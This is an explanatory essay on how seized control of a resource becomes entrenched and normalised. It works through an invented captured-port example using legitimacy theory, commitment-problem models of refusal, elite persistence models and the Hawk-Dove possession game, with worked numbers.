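# How illegitimately held control over valuable resources becomes entrenched and normalised

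## What it means for seized control to become entrenched and normal

Illegitimately held control becomes entrenched when the party that took a valuable resource without right becomes hard to dislodge, and normalised when other people come to treat that control as ordinary. The resource may be land, an industry, a government or a technology. Political scientists, economists, lawyers and philosophers have each studied parts of the subject, mostly separately, and they use several of its key terms in different senses.

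An invented case helps to keep those senses apart. A public harbour authority runs a country's only port under national law. An armed faction drives out the authority's staff, takes over the docks and starts charging every ship that unloads. Thirty years later, the faction still holds the port and has dredged the channel, hired a generation of dockworkers and leased the warehouses to merchants. The government has never dropped its claim to the port, but it pays the harbour dues like everyone else.

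It is easy to run four facts about this port together. The faction has control, since it decides which ships dock and what they pay. Whether it has a right to decide depends on how it got the port and on what could justify its staying. How hard it would be to remove depends on guns, money and the number of people who would lose by its going. And whether merchants, dockworkers and neighbouring states accept it is a fact about them. Thirty years of possession prove only the control. They are some evidence that removal is hard, weaker evidence of acceptance, and on their own no evidence of a right. (Some legal systems do let long possession ripen into a right, but that is a claim about what ought to follow from the thirty years, and it needs its own argument.)

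The holder is the party with actual control of a resource, rightful or not. A claimant is a party with a competing claim, usually the one that lost the resource. If a faction seizes a port from the government, the faction is the holder and the government is a claimant.

### Two senses of legitimacy

The word "legitimate" can mean either that someone has a right to power or that people accept their power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes a descriptive concept, which concerns people's beliefs about authority, from a normative one, which concerns whether the authority is justified. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, draws the same distinction between the questions of why people put up with power and whether they should.

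The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard account of legitimacy in the descriptive sense. He held that every system of authority depends on people believing in it, which they may do because the order is old, because they have faith in the ruler, or because they trust its legality. He thought this belief was worth studying because it makes behaviour more stable than self-interest or habit does. A social scientist who calls the faction's rule legitimate in this sense is reporting that people at the port believe in it, and a philosopher can accept that report while still judging that the faction stole control of the port.

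*The Legitimation of Power* (Beetham, 1991) calls Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". Beetham argues that Weber's definition of legitimacy turns a question about a regime into one about public opinion, which the powerful can influence, and leaves social scientists unable to explain why people stop obeying. For Beetham, power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, whether or not they have drawn that conclusion themselves. In his example, British voters still believed that elections should represent them while results reflected the votes cast less and less, so the electoral system's legitimacy weakened before the public acknowledged it.

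Beetham's own test has three parts, and power can pass each to a greater or lesser degree. One is whether the holder acquired and uses its power according to established rules. The faction plainly fails on acquisition, and Beetham thinks an illegal acquisition usually does more damage than a breach in how someone exercises power, because it affects everything that follows. Another is whether the rules can be justified by beliefs that rulers and ruled share about where authority comes from, who is fit to hold it and whose interests it should serve. A well-dredged channel helps the faction on whose interests it serves, but not on the source of its authority if the townspeople think a port belongs to the public.

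The remaining part is consent, which for Beetham means public acts that count as consent in that society, such as swearing an oath or signing a contract. Motive does not matter much. A merchant who leases a warehouse purely for profit still takes on an obligation and gives the faction a signature to show outsiders. Beetham discounts consent given under manifest duress, but this rule is hard to apply to the port. A merchant with no other harbour to use is somewhere between striking a bargain and acting under duress, so the leases are poor evidence for or against consent.

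None of this is a moral judgement. Beetham measures power against the beliefs of the society it operates in and leaves universal standards to philosophers. If everyone in a society believed that conquest confers ownership, the faction would do fairly well on his test, but whether its control was morally right would remain an open question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this distinction with the term "de facto authority", which describes a body that claims the right to rule and meets with enough acquiescence to rule in fact, whether or not it has that right.

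Normalisation changes whether people believe the control is legitimate. Suppose a faction seizes a port by force. In the first year most people there call its members thieves, but by the thirtieth most call it the harbour company. That change is no reason to think the seizure was justified. General acceptance may carry some moral weight, since peace at the port is valuable. This is a reason to leave the faction in control, but it does not show that the faction was entitled to control the port.

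### Entrenchment, normalisation and the baseline

Entrenchment is the process by which removing a holder becomes harder or less likely over time. It comes in degrees and can end. *Entrenchment* (Starr, 2019), a sociologist's study of democratic societies, examines changes that opponents find difficult to undo but sometimes overturn. In *Democracy's Long Game*, a conversation with DiMaggio, Starr described a high barrier to reversal, short of permanence. People can build the barrier on purpose, for instance by writing a rule into a constitution. It can also grow out of an arrangement's effects, as when Social Security, the American public pension scheme, created its own supporters. At the port, a sea wall with guns on it would be a deliberate barrier, but dockworkers whose wages depend on the faction may protect it just as well without anybody having planned it.

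By Starr's account, the money invested in enslaved people in 1860 exceeded all American investment in railroads and manufacturing, yet a war ended slavery within five years. Starr also cautions that an arrangement may look solid only because no determined opponent has attacked it. Thirty quiet years at the port could mean that control there is hard to break, or that the government was busy elsewhere, and observers usually have to guess how hard removal would be until somebody tries.

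Normalisation concerns what people regard as ordinary, which easily shades into what they regard as acceptable. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, argue that judgements of what is normal are partly descriptive and partly prescriptive. Their earlier conference paper, *Folk Judgments of Normality*, used three experiments to test the hypothesis that people draw on both the average and the ideal when they decide what is normal. *Caught in the normalisation trap*, a Gulf News opinion piece on the research, argues that as Donald Trump kept doing things people had once thought outlandish, his conduct would come to seem more normal and therefore less bad. If that is right, each year of paying dues to the faction makes the payment seem a little less objectionable, even without a new argument for it. Applying experimental findings about such judgements to decades of political life is still an inference.

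The change is easiest to see in people's baseline, the arrangement against which they judge gains, losses and who is the aggressor. In the week after a faction seizes the harbour, the baseline is still the old harbour authority. People see the faction's dues as robbery, and soldiers who march on the docks as righting a wrong. Once the baseline has moved to the faction's rule, people see the same soldiers as starting a war. If the faction then offers to hand back half the docks, they consider the offer generous, though their parents would have seen a thief keeping half of what it stole. Baselines may move at different speeds, and some may not move at all. Harbour staff who lost their jobs may keep the old one until they die.

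Entrenchment and normalisation often reinforce each other, but each can happen alone. Suppose the faction never won anybody over, and it keeps the docks because a foreign fleet has promised to shell the town if anyone attacks. It adds to its walls every year, and the townspeople want it gone but cannot remove it. Beetham accepts that power of this kind can last, but it needs far more coercion, which is expensive, and nothing else protects it if coercion fails. On his account, the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell quickly once Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would no longer rescue them. The faction, similarly, is entrenched only as long as people believe the fleet would carry out its threat.

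Now suppose that the faction's founders have died and their heirs run a harbour company without guards. Their only legal claim to the harbour is a licence that parliament could cancel by a simple majority. Nobody proposes cancelling it, because the townspeople think of the company much as they think of the post office. Their acceptance protects the company in a weak sense, since it makes removal less likely, but nothing would prevent removal if public opinion turned against the company.

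The two ports could look alike from a distance, since both are quiet. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) explains why quiet is poor evidence. Those who hold political authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage may widen over the years until the weaker side no longer thinks it worth fighting in the open. Power then becomes both more unequal and less visible. Beetham advises looking at laws and public acts, and considers it a mistake to ask people whether they believe a power is legitimate. That seems too strict for tracking normalisation, since attitudes are what changes, although people who live beside a garrison have good reasons to lie to an interviewer.

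### Path dependence and lock-in

Some writers use "path dependence" for any case in which early events that could have gone otherwise shape later outcomes, even if an early event matters because it provoked a reaction in the opposite direction. Pierson prefers the narrower usage of the political scientist Margaret Levi, who reserves the term for cases in which reversing course becomes very hard once a country has started down a path.

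His illustration is an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If red comes up, the urn holds two reds and one black, and the chance rises to 2/3. After n reds in a row it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The first draw changes the share of red balls by a sixth, whereas a draw from an urn of a thousand balls changes it by less than a thousandth. The share therefore settles down, but nobody can predict at the start where it will settle, because in a long run every final proportion is equally likely.

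The port could have had an early draw too, such as a storm that delayed the government's troopships in the first week. In better weather, the faction might have been gone by the end of that week. Pierson also notes that such a process can settle on a worse outcome than the one it shut out, so the faction's survival is weak evidence that it runs the port well. Unlike the balls in the urn, the faction is trying to win, and it writes the harbour rules. Pierson treats this use of authority as a separate source of path dependence.

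Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. The philosopher William MacAskill uses this definition, which comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He prefers it to defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave, because some of the cases he worries about involve rulers who could change course but never will. He concedes that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and other path dependence, since the difference is in how much uncertainty disappears.

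Lock-in and entrenchment can also occur separately. The faction might be immovable for the next ten years while the port's fate over the next century remains far from settled. Or the government might dissolve without a successor, making it almost impossible to return the port to it, even if the faction falls the following year. The terms have a particular use in writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Forethought argues that AGI could let rulers extend a short hold on power indefinitely. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs distinguish the acquisition of power from its structural entrenchment.

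### When the illegitimacy is itself in dispute

The faction has so far been assumed to be in the wrong, but real cases are seldom so clear. Control is illegitimate if someone gained or kept it in breach of rules or consent that those affected could fairly insist on. Most disputes are about what they could fairly insist on. The faction may answer that the harbour authority itself took the docks from fishing villages a century earlier, or that people on the coast never agreed to the law the faction broke. If the villages' descendants are the rightful claimants, the government merely held the docks before the faction did.

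Even people who agree on how control was seized can dispute whether it is legitimate, because philosophers disagree about the test for legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises John Locke as holding that authority is legitimate only if it was transferred to the ruler by consent. Thomas Hobbes thought that a promise to obey a threatening power creates a sovereign as legitimate as any other, so long as it protects its subjects. A faction that seized a whole country would fail Locke's test immediately, but it might pass Hobbes's within a month if the people promised to obey it and it protected them.

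The mechanisms that protect a wrongful holder also protect a rightful one. For this reason, Starr uses "entrenchment" as a neutral word, applying it to the rule of law as readily as to privilege. Had the harbour authority repelled the attack, its own leases and dockworkers, and the town's habits, would have protected it in the same way, and few people would have complained. So nobody can identify wrongdoers by looking for entrenchment. A reform that made all long-held control easier to overturn would also leave a port's rightful owner more exposed to the next faction that tried to seize it.

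### Kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence about how such holdings last can mislead in a different way. Formal models derive behaviour from assumptions about what holders and claimants want and know. They can show that a calculating faction might refuse a generous price for the port, but not that any actual faction refused for that reason. Experimenters can isolate a cause because they decide who owns what, but the stakes are usually small and an hour has to represent thirty years. Case histories have real stakes and record the order of events, but historians tend to choose dramatic cases, in which many causes act at once. Statistical studies compare many families or places, but the families that kept their wealth may differ from the rest in ways that were never recorded. Anyone who compiles a list of seized territories or offices must decide what counts as a seizure and when it ended,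 and the list will omit every attempt that people were too afraid to make. Legal doctrine is good evidence of when courts accept old possession, but much poorer evidence of what the people who live alongside the holder think of it.

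## Models of why a holder refuses to give a resource back

A faction that has seized a port may turn down a price well above what the port earns, even without pride or miscalculation, if it doubts that the payments will continue. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A deal that would benefit both sides fails because nothing can make one side keep its promise later.

The idea comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions, rational states on both sides would prefer some settlement to a risky and costly fight. The puzzle is why leaders fail to reach that settlement. A standoff over a port raises the same puzzle, since the two sides could have divided the money they spend on guards and raids.

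### An offer that nobody can guarantee

Suppose the port brings the faction 100 a year, and the faction values each year's money at 0.9 of the previous year's. Secure possession is then worth 100 + 90 + 81 + … = 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000. The port is worth 130 a year to the government, because it would stop paying dues and could run the customs house itself. The government offers the faction 110 a year, forever, to leave. If both sides could rely on that offer, it would be worth 1,100 to the faction, and the government would gain 20 a year.

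But the faction gives up the docks now and collects the money later. Suppose the first payment is certain, the government keeps paying in each later year with probability p, and it never resumes after a default. The offer is then worth 110/(1 − 0.9p). At p = 0.8 that is 393, far less than the 1,000 that secure possession is worth. The offer is worth more than secure possession only if p is at least about 0.989, meaning a yearly chance of default of no more than about one in ninety. That is a lot to expect of a government that will by then own the port and be paying 110 a year to people it regards as thieves.

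Raising the price does not help much. At p = 0.8 the government would have to offer 280 a year, more than twice what the port is worth to it, and the larger bill would make it more tempted to stop paying. A single payment of 1,000 on the day of the handover would solve the problem if the government could borrow the money. An outside guarantor whom both sides trusted would also solve it.

All this assumes that the faction faces no risk of losing the port. If its control also has only a 0.8 probability of surviving each year, keeping the port is worth 100/(1 − 0.72), or 357, and the faction should accept the offer worth 393, even though the government is no more trustworthy than before.

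| Yearly chance that the faction keeps its grip | Value of keeping the port | Yearly reliability the promise needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 0.989 |
| 0.95 | 690 | 0.934 |
| 0.90 | 526 | 0.879 |
| 0.80 | 357 | 0.769 |
| 0.50 | 182 | 0.439 |

In effect, the faction is comparing its trust in the government with its trust in its own guns. Its patience also affects the choice. A secure faction that valued next year's money only half as much as this year's would accept a promise with a reliability of 0.9, because it would care less about what either arrangement might pay in distant years.

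The faction's leaders also have to think about what happens to them personally. Suppose that in the year the government breaks its promise it also puts them on trial, and that they count a trial as a loss of 500. With the promise and the grip both at 0.8, the expected loss from a trial is 321, which reduces the value of the offer from 393 to 71. If being overthrown would lead to the same trial, the value of keeping the port also falls by 321, to 36, so surrender is still the better choice.

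Leaders' willingness to surrender depends on whether a trial is more likely or harsher after surrender than after defeat. Leaders who still had their guards might escape by sea if they lost a battle, whereas those who had disbanded their guards would be arrested. If only surrender exposes them to a trial, the reliability they need from the promise rises from 0.769 to 0.904. Offers of exile or amnesty are attempts to remove this added risk of surrendering.

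### When the resource is itself a source of power

The arithmetic took p as given. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a reason to expect p to be low, which is that the handover itself changes who is strong. In Powell's model, two sides divide a stream of income, and either can use force to lock in a share of it, although force destroys part of the total. A side that is weak today but will be strong tomorrow has to buy off its opponent with promises that it will want to break once it is strong.

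Suppose again that the port's whole stream of income is worth 1,000, and that in a fight today the faction could expect to secure 700 and the government 200, with the other 100 wasted. A deal could save that 100. But once the government has the docks, it could secure 800 by force, so it would never settle for less. The most it can credibly leave to the faction in future is 200, which is worth 180 today. Even if the government adds all of this year's income, its best credible offer is 280, so the faction refuses because it can expect 700 from fighting.

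Powell's general condition for this kind of breakdown is

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

where B is the value of the whole stream, M₁ and M₂ are what the rising side and the declining side can each lock in by force, and δ is the weight on next year's money. The left side measures how far power is about to shift, and the right side measures what the two would save by not fighting. At the port the shift is 0.9 × 800 − 200, or 520, and the saving is 100.

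Fearon treated several kinds of war as separate commitment problems, including preventive wars against a rising power and disputes over assets that give their holder a military advantage, such as the Golan Heights. Powell shows that one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, can produce all of them. Of these cases, a seized port is most like the Golan Heights, because whoever holds it can use it to keep it.

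Fearon later found that a holder who fears further demands may still concede a great deal if each step is small. In that model, as Powell describes it, the claimant asks for a little more every round and always leaves the holder just indifferent between conceding and fighting. The two never fight, and the holder ends up no better off than if it had fought at the start. The holder may refuse, however, when the next concession would make the claimant's odds of victory jump, for instance when the next slice of territory contains a mountain pass. At the port, the faction might hand back one warehouse after another and then refuse to part with the fort at the harbour mouth. Powell adds that the jump may have to be large. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the port's value, war becomes certain only when a concession moves the odds of victory by at least 25 percentage points.

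Powell thinks other accounts of refusal explain less than their supporters claim. A commitment problem also underlies disputes over indivisible goods, such as sacred places that neither side will share, though some scholars blame the indivisibility itself. The two sides could draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them and avoid the destruction. If they don't, it is because neither trusts the loser to hand the good over.

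A faction may also refuse because it underestimates the government's strength. Powell accepts that this matters early in a conflict. But it explains long conflicts poorly, because each side usually knows what the other can do after a few years of fighting. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least a decade.

### Handing over the title and keeping the control

A holder can also give up its formal position but keep most of the benefits. Suppose parliament puts the port under an elected board. The faction's members lose their authority but keep their money and gunmen, which they can use to bribe or threaten the board. *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models this response to explain why Latin American countries kept changing their constitutions while the treatment of farm workers changed very little.

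Their model separates de jure power, which formal rules assign through votes or offices, from de facto power, which comes from wealth, weapons or organisation. The model has M landowning families and a large population of workers. Wages are either competitive or repressed to what workers could earn from their own small-scale production. Repression moves income from workers to landowners without changing output. Each family gains ΔR·L/M, where ΔR is the extra return per unit of land and L/M is the family's share of the land.

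Each period runs as follows.

1. The country starts as a democracy (D) or a nondemocracy (N). Each family decides how much to spend on de facto power, for example on bribes or paramilitaries. If θ is one family's spending and Z the total, the elite's power is φZ, where φ measures how much power a unit of money buys.
2. Chance determines the citizens' de facto power, ω. In a democracy they also have a fixed de jure advantage, η, so their power is ω + η. In a nondemocracy it is just ω.
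3. The stronger side chooses this period's wage system and next period's political regime. The elite choose repression and nondemocracy, and the citizens choose competitive wages and democracy.

A family in a nondemocracy therefore chooses its spending θ to maximise

−θ + p(N)·[Rʳ·L/M + β·V(N)] + (1 − p(N))·[Rᶜ·L/M + β·V(D)]

Here p(N) is the chance that the elite win, Rʳ and Rᶜ are the returns on land under repressed and competitive wages, β is the weight on the next period, and V(N) and V(D) are what each regime is worth to the family from then on. The problem in a democracy is the same, except that the chance of winning is p(D) and the elite must also overcome η.

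Each family spends until another unit of money brings in exactly one unit of expected benefit. With f as the probability density of ω, this gives

in nondemocracy: φ·f(φMθ(N))·[ΔR·L/M + β(V(N) − V(D))] = 1

in democracy: φ·f(φMθ(D) − η)·[ΔR·L/M + β(V(N) − V(D))] = 1

The term in square brackets is the prize for winning, and it is the same in both lines. So is φ. The two values of f must then be equal as well, and in equilibrium that happens only if φMθ(D) − η equals φMθ(N). Rearranged:

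θ(D) = θ(N) + η/(φM)

Suppose there are three families, each unit of money buys two units of power, and democracy gives the citizens an advantage of 12 units of power. Each family then spends 2 more units of money. Their combined 6 extra units buy 12 units of power, which exactly cancels the citizens' advantage. So p(D) = p(N), meaning repressed wages are just as likely under democracy as without it. Acemoglu and Robinson call this invariance. Regimes still change because ω is random, but the change doesn't affect how likely workers are to face repressed wages.

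In the model, the elite are also more likely to win when repression is more profitable and when there are fewer families, since each family is tempted to leave the spending to the others. More patient families spend more, because part of the return comes later. Patience therefore helps to preserve repression, much as it made the faction at the port harder to buy out, whereas in many economic models it improves the outcome.

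Surprisingly, strengthening democracy by raising η makes the elite more likely to win, because they will spend more to avoid a democracy that is more expensive to overcome. But if η is so large that citizens, even in the citizens' worst year, would outweigh an elite that spent nothing, a little spending by one family alone gives the elite no chance of winning. There is then an equilibrium in which all the families stop spending and democracy lasts forever. An equilibrium in which they keep spending may also exist, so the outcome can depend on what the families expect of one another.

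Exact invariance requires that democracy add a fixed amount to the citizens' power, that money buy power at a constant rate that is the same in both regimes, and that a victorious elite be able to restore repression at once. Acemoglu and Robinson say that full offset is a special case. The assumption that citizens never respond seems at least as important. Their de facto power is a random draw, so they cannot organise harder when the landowners start hiring gunmen. Reform in the model changes the voting rules but never confiscates land, and the same families own it throughout.

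The offset is only partial when some of these assumptions are relaxed. If democracy makes bribes and paramilitaries less effective, so that φ is lower there, the elite still spend on power but win less often than they would in a nondemocracy. The offset is also partial if a returning elite can restore repression only gradually. Each regime then tends to persist, so a country that is democratic today is more likely than a nondemocracy to be democratic tomorrow.

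Acemoglu and Robinson also consider a case in which overthrowing democracy takes more power than controlling its economic policy. If the elite are stronger than the citizens, but not by enough to abolish elections, they set wages and let elections continue, an outcome Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy. Under their assumptions, wage repression is even more likely than in a nondemocracy, because elite families in a democracy spend both to control wages and for the chance to end democracy. This result depends on a particular shape for the distribution of ω, without which repression may be no more likely in a democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson also have to assume that citizens get some separate benefit from democracy, since otherwise they would have no reason to vote for it.

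The paper uses cases such as Colombia to illustrate its argument, not to test it. Colombia's Liberal and Conservative parties agreed in 1958 to split the legislature equally and alternate the presidency. When a new party, the Unión Patriótica, won seats in 1986, hundreds of its members were murdered, and by 1988 the party was finished, though elections continued throughout. Historians could explain Colombia's violence in other ways, but the case does show how de facto power can make a formal right to compete for office meaningless.

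### Increasing returns

Both models treat the port, or the land, as earning a fixed amount, but in practice a holder builds on what it has taken. Economists call the self-reinforcing pattern of the urn and its coloured balls increasing returns. Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that produce this pattern in technology, and the port meets all four. Dredging the channel was expensive, and the cost per ship falls as more ships use it (high set-up costs). The pilots have learned the currents. Merchants gain from using the same docks as their customers (a coordination effect). A merchant who expects the faction to last will sign a long lease with it, which helps the faction last.

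This is difficult to apply to a seized resource because most of these returns come from the port itself, not from the faction. The channel would be just as deep under the harbour authority, and the pilots would still know the currents. If the faction's improvements raise the port's income from 100 to 150 for anyone who runs it, the faction has more to lose, but the government can also afford to pay more. Increasing returns protect the faction only to the extent that a handover would destroy them. If the port earned 150 under the faction and 100 under anyone else, no offer funded from the port's income could match what the faction already had, even if everyone trusted the government completely.

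Some investments keep their value only while a particular faction is in charge. Leases may be void once the faction goes, and brokers who have spent twenty years learning how to get permits from its officials would have to start again. The economist Douglass North made this point about institutions in general, and Pierson repeats his example that where the rules reward piracy, people invest in becoming good pirates. The brokers may defend the faction even if they dislike it. The faction can also create such dependants itself by handing out licences that only it will honour.

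Pierson argues that earlier commitments in these processes go on producing benefits, so it is reasonable to take them into account. This makes them different from sunk costs, which economists define as money that nobody can recover and that should therefore not affect the next decision. If the faction spent 300 on dredging, the 300 is gone, but the deeper channel still brings in larger ships. A faction that kept the port merely because it had spent the 300 would be making a different kind of decision, closer to the attachment that psychologists study in owners.

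The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that increasing returns can protect a bad arrangement for long where a better one is available, because investors can usually profit by financing the better one. By their reasoning, if the harbour authority would run the port far better, somebody should lend it the money to buy the faction out. Pierson answers that nobody can patent a new political institution or raise venture capital for it, and that Liebowitz and Margolis assume working property rights and financial markets, which are institutions that also had to be built. His answer seems right for the port, because the lender would need a court to enforce the loan, and if both sides obeyed a court, the faction would probably not have the port.

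### Divided holders, and holders who leave

A faction's leaders and followers may not want the same thing. Powell describes a version of the model in which a state contains two groups, and the one in power decides whether to settle or fight. That group may reject a settlement that would make the state as a whole richer if settling would also make the group more likely to lose power at home.

Suppose the leaders of the faction take 80% of its income while they are in charge and would get 20% if rivals inside the faction replaced them. If they keep the port, the faction earns 100 a year and they have a 90% chance of staying in charge, so their expected income is 74 a year. If they sell it for a guaranteed 110 a year, their chance of staying in charge falls to 40%, because guards without a port have less reason to obey them. Their expected income then falls to 48. The faction would gain 10 a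 year from the sale, but its leaders refuse it. The rivals could promise to make up the leaders' loss, but once in charge they would have no reason to pay.

Treating the holder as a single actor can make a deal look easier than it is. It can also hide a way to reach one. Followers who would gain from a sale might remove the leaders who are blocking it, so a claimant might do better to make its offer to the followers.

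The models can also explain why some holders leave. The holder's grip may weaken, as in the port example, a guarantor may make the promise believable, or the resource may stop being worth the trouble. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that better-paid work outside the estates would reduce what landowners gain from repression, and so their reason to spend on power. They also argue that reform works best when it changes formal rules and economic resources at the same time, citing England's Glorious Revolution of 1688, which removed a king, strengthened Parliament and shifted economic resources.

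Guarding a resource also costs money, which Powell notes most models of war omit. If the faction had to spend 61 of its 100 a year on guards to keep its control secure, possession would be worth 390, slightly less than the government's unreliable offer of 393. But a faction facing high guarding costs might attack the government to remove the threat rather than withdraw. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might similarly drive the United States to start a war.

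This flexibility is also a weakness. If the faction stays, an analyst can say that it distrusted the government, and if it leaves, that it was losing control of the resource. Neither explanation can be proved wrong if the only evidence for it is the decision itself. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, similarly argues that the conditions in Fearon's account of war are necessary but not sufficient, so whether war breaks out in a particular case is partly a matter of chance. Two factions with the same guns and the same offer might choose differently. To test the commitment explanation, an analyst would have to estimate how reliable the promise looked, and how secure the faction's control was, before the faction gave its answer.

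## Models of why others stop contesting possession

However stubborn the faction is, fighting over the port will end only if other people stop trying to take it. They may stop even though they could win some of the fights and think the faction has no right to be there. The simplest model of this comes from biology, where it was used to explain why animals so often settle territorial disputes without injuring each other.

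### The Hawk-Dove game

In the Hawk-Dove game, two players compete for a prize. Each either fights, or makes a show of strength and backs off if the other fights. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) used the game to ask which behaviour would survive in a population over time.

Suppose the prize is worth 40 and the loser of a fight is 100 worse off. When two fighters meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects (40 − 100)/2, or −30. When a fighter meets a yielder, the fighter takes the 40 and the yielder gets nothing. When two yielders meet, each expects 20.

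If everyone yielded, a lone fighter would get 40 while the others got about 20. If everyone fought, a lone yielder would get 0 while the others averaged about −30. The population settles where fighting and yielding give the same average payoff. If players fight with probability P, a yielder expects 20(1 − P) and a fighter expects −30P + 40(1 − P). These are equal at P = 0.4, which is the prize (40) divided by the cost of a fight (100), and everyone then averages 12. Both players fight in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of meetings. Lecture notes from the University of Helsinki (2011) give the same formula. Each fight wastes 100, or 50 per player, which lowers the average payoff from 20 to 12.

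Now suppose that players can see which of them already has the resource, and that some adopt a rule: fight if you possess, yield if you do not. Biologists call this strategy Bourgeois. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland give its payoffs as formulas, which produce these numbers if each player is the possessor half the time:

| Strategy | Against a fighter | Against a yielder | Against a rule-follower |
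|---|---|---|---|
| Always fight | −30 | 40 | 5 |
| Always yield | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Follow the possession rule | −15 | 30 | 20 |

Once everyone follows the rule, nobody fights and the average is 20. A lone player who always fights wins 40 as possessor but expects −30 as newcomer, for an average of 5. One who always yields averages 10. Maynard Smith and Parker would therefore call the rule an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that rare players who behave differently cannot spread through the population. The rule can also spread from a few followers. In a population that fights 40% of the time, a single rule-follower averages the same 12 as everyone else, and followers do better when they meet each other.

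In biology, the payoffs are offspring. Among people, a strategy would have to spread through learning or copying, which is less closely tied to payoffs.

### How a thief comes to count as the possessor

A player who follows this rule considers only who has the resource now, not how they got it. If the faction drove out the harbour authority last year, a rival gang that follows the rule will yield to the faction just as it would have yielded to the authority. The rule therefore protects a thief once others see the thief as the possessor.

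Rivals can stop contesting possession quickly. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment in which the primatologist Hans Kummer left a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When Kummer let him in, the second male avoided a fight and left the first in possession. The same two males later swapped roles with another female, and again the first arrival kept her, so strength alone did not explain the result.

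The party that has just lost a resource may not accept the new possessor's claim. When experimenters removed a male baboon from his troop, other males took over his females, and they fought when he came back. In another experiment, Gilbert let two male swallowtail butterflies occupy the same hilltop on alternate days. When he released both on the same day after two weeks, each had reason to behave as the owner, and they had a long and damaging fight.

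In the weeks after a seizure at the port, the authority's staff would still think of the docks as theirs, and the faction would already think of them as its own. Since both sides consider themselves the possessor, following the possession rule would lead them to fight. On this model, the risk of fighting is greatest while people disagree about who the possessor is, and it falls as they come to agree.

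Rivals may give way to a possessor even if they disagree about who would win a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker found that contestants can settle disputes by a mark that poorly indicates who is stronger, so long as both can read the mark accurately. If the prize is worth 40 and the loser of a fight loses 100, a newcomer gains by challenging a determined possessor only if its chance of winning exceeds 100/140, or about 71%. A government with a two-in-three chance of defeating a determined faction that holds the resource would therefore do better not to challenge it.

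A rule that the rightful owner fights and the thief yields would be just as stable if everybody could tell the two apart, but usually they can't or won't. If both sides claimed to be the rightful owner in 16% of meetings, and fought each time, the average payoff would fall to 12, no better than with no rule. Courts can make such a rule workable by deciding whose title is good. Bare possession should therefore matter most where no court can bind both sides, as when one state seizes a small part of another's territory.

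The average of 20 assumes that everyone takes turns as possessor, but at the port the faction always has the docks and the government never does. The government gets 0 from each meeting, which is less than the 12 it would average with no convention. It still yields because fighting would bring −30, so people can go on respecting a convention even when they would be better off without it.

### When the prize is worth a fight

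All this depends on the prize being worth less than the cost of losing a fight. A newcomer who challenges an equally strong possessor gains, on average, half the prize minus half the cost, so challenging is better than yielding once the prize exceeds the cost. With a prize of 150 and a cost of 100, rule-followers average 75 and a lone player who always fights averages 87.5, so fighting spreads and the convention collapses.

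Possession alone protects very valuable resources least, but whether others contest a resource depends on its value relative to what they would lose in a failed attack. A port worth 1,000 could go uncontested if attackers would lose more than 1,000 by failing, and the holder can increase that loss with walls and reprisals. This is one way entrenchment can produce the period without challenges in which control becomes normalised.

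Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that respect for possession itself changes how much a territory is worth relative to what an animal risks by fighting for it. If everyone respects possession, whoever wins a territory will keep it for a long time, so the prize is larger. And an animal that can't breed without a territory, in a place where vacancies are rare, gives up almost nothing by risking its life. Respect for possession thus creates a class of permanent losers with no reason to respect it, a result Grafen calls the desperado effect.

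Suppose a dockworker sacked by the faction can expect to earn 100 elsewhere, and would lose all of it if he joined a raid that failed. With 40 to gain from the raid, he stays at home. If the faction then has him barred from other work, and he expects to earn only 10, he joins the raid. A prudent holder would therefore leave its victims something to lose. Grafen contrasts this with deference based on age, which can be stable because young animals will have their own turn if they survive. Claimants who expect to win office at the next election may wait for a similar reason.

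Grafen also doubted that animals respect possession as much as they seem to. An intruder looking for a weak owner will approach many territories and leave most of them immediately, so an observer will record many peaceful retreats before the one serious fight. The government might likewise be probing the faction's defences.

### Why possession and not some other mark

The opposite rule, under which newcomers fight and possessors yield, also gives everyone an average of 20. A lone individual following the possession rule in such a population would average −5. The basic game favours neither rule. Yet when Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell wrote *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* (2006), they knew of only two species, a social spider and a captive fish, in which newcomers systematically win.

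Kokko and her co-authors explain respect for ownership by how fighting changes the number of rivals. In their model, animals without a territory can challenge an owner or wait for one to die. The more they challenge, the more of them die in fights, which shortens the wait for the rest and makes waiting more worthwhile. Having fewer challengers also makes a territory more worth defending. They ran the model with 1,000 random sets of death rates and other conditions, each time starting from a population in which everyone fought. Full or partial respect for owners evolved in 592 runs, universal fighting persisted in 398, and the opposite rule appeared in 10. In those 10, owners' background death rate averaged 44 times that of the animals without territories.

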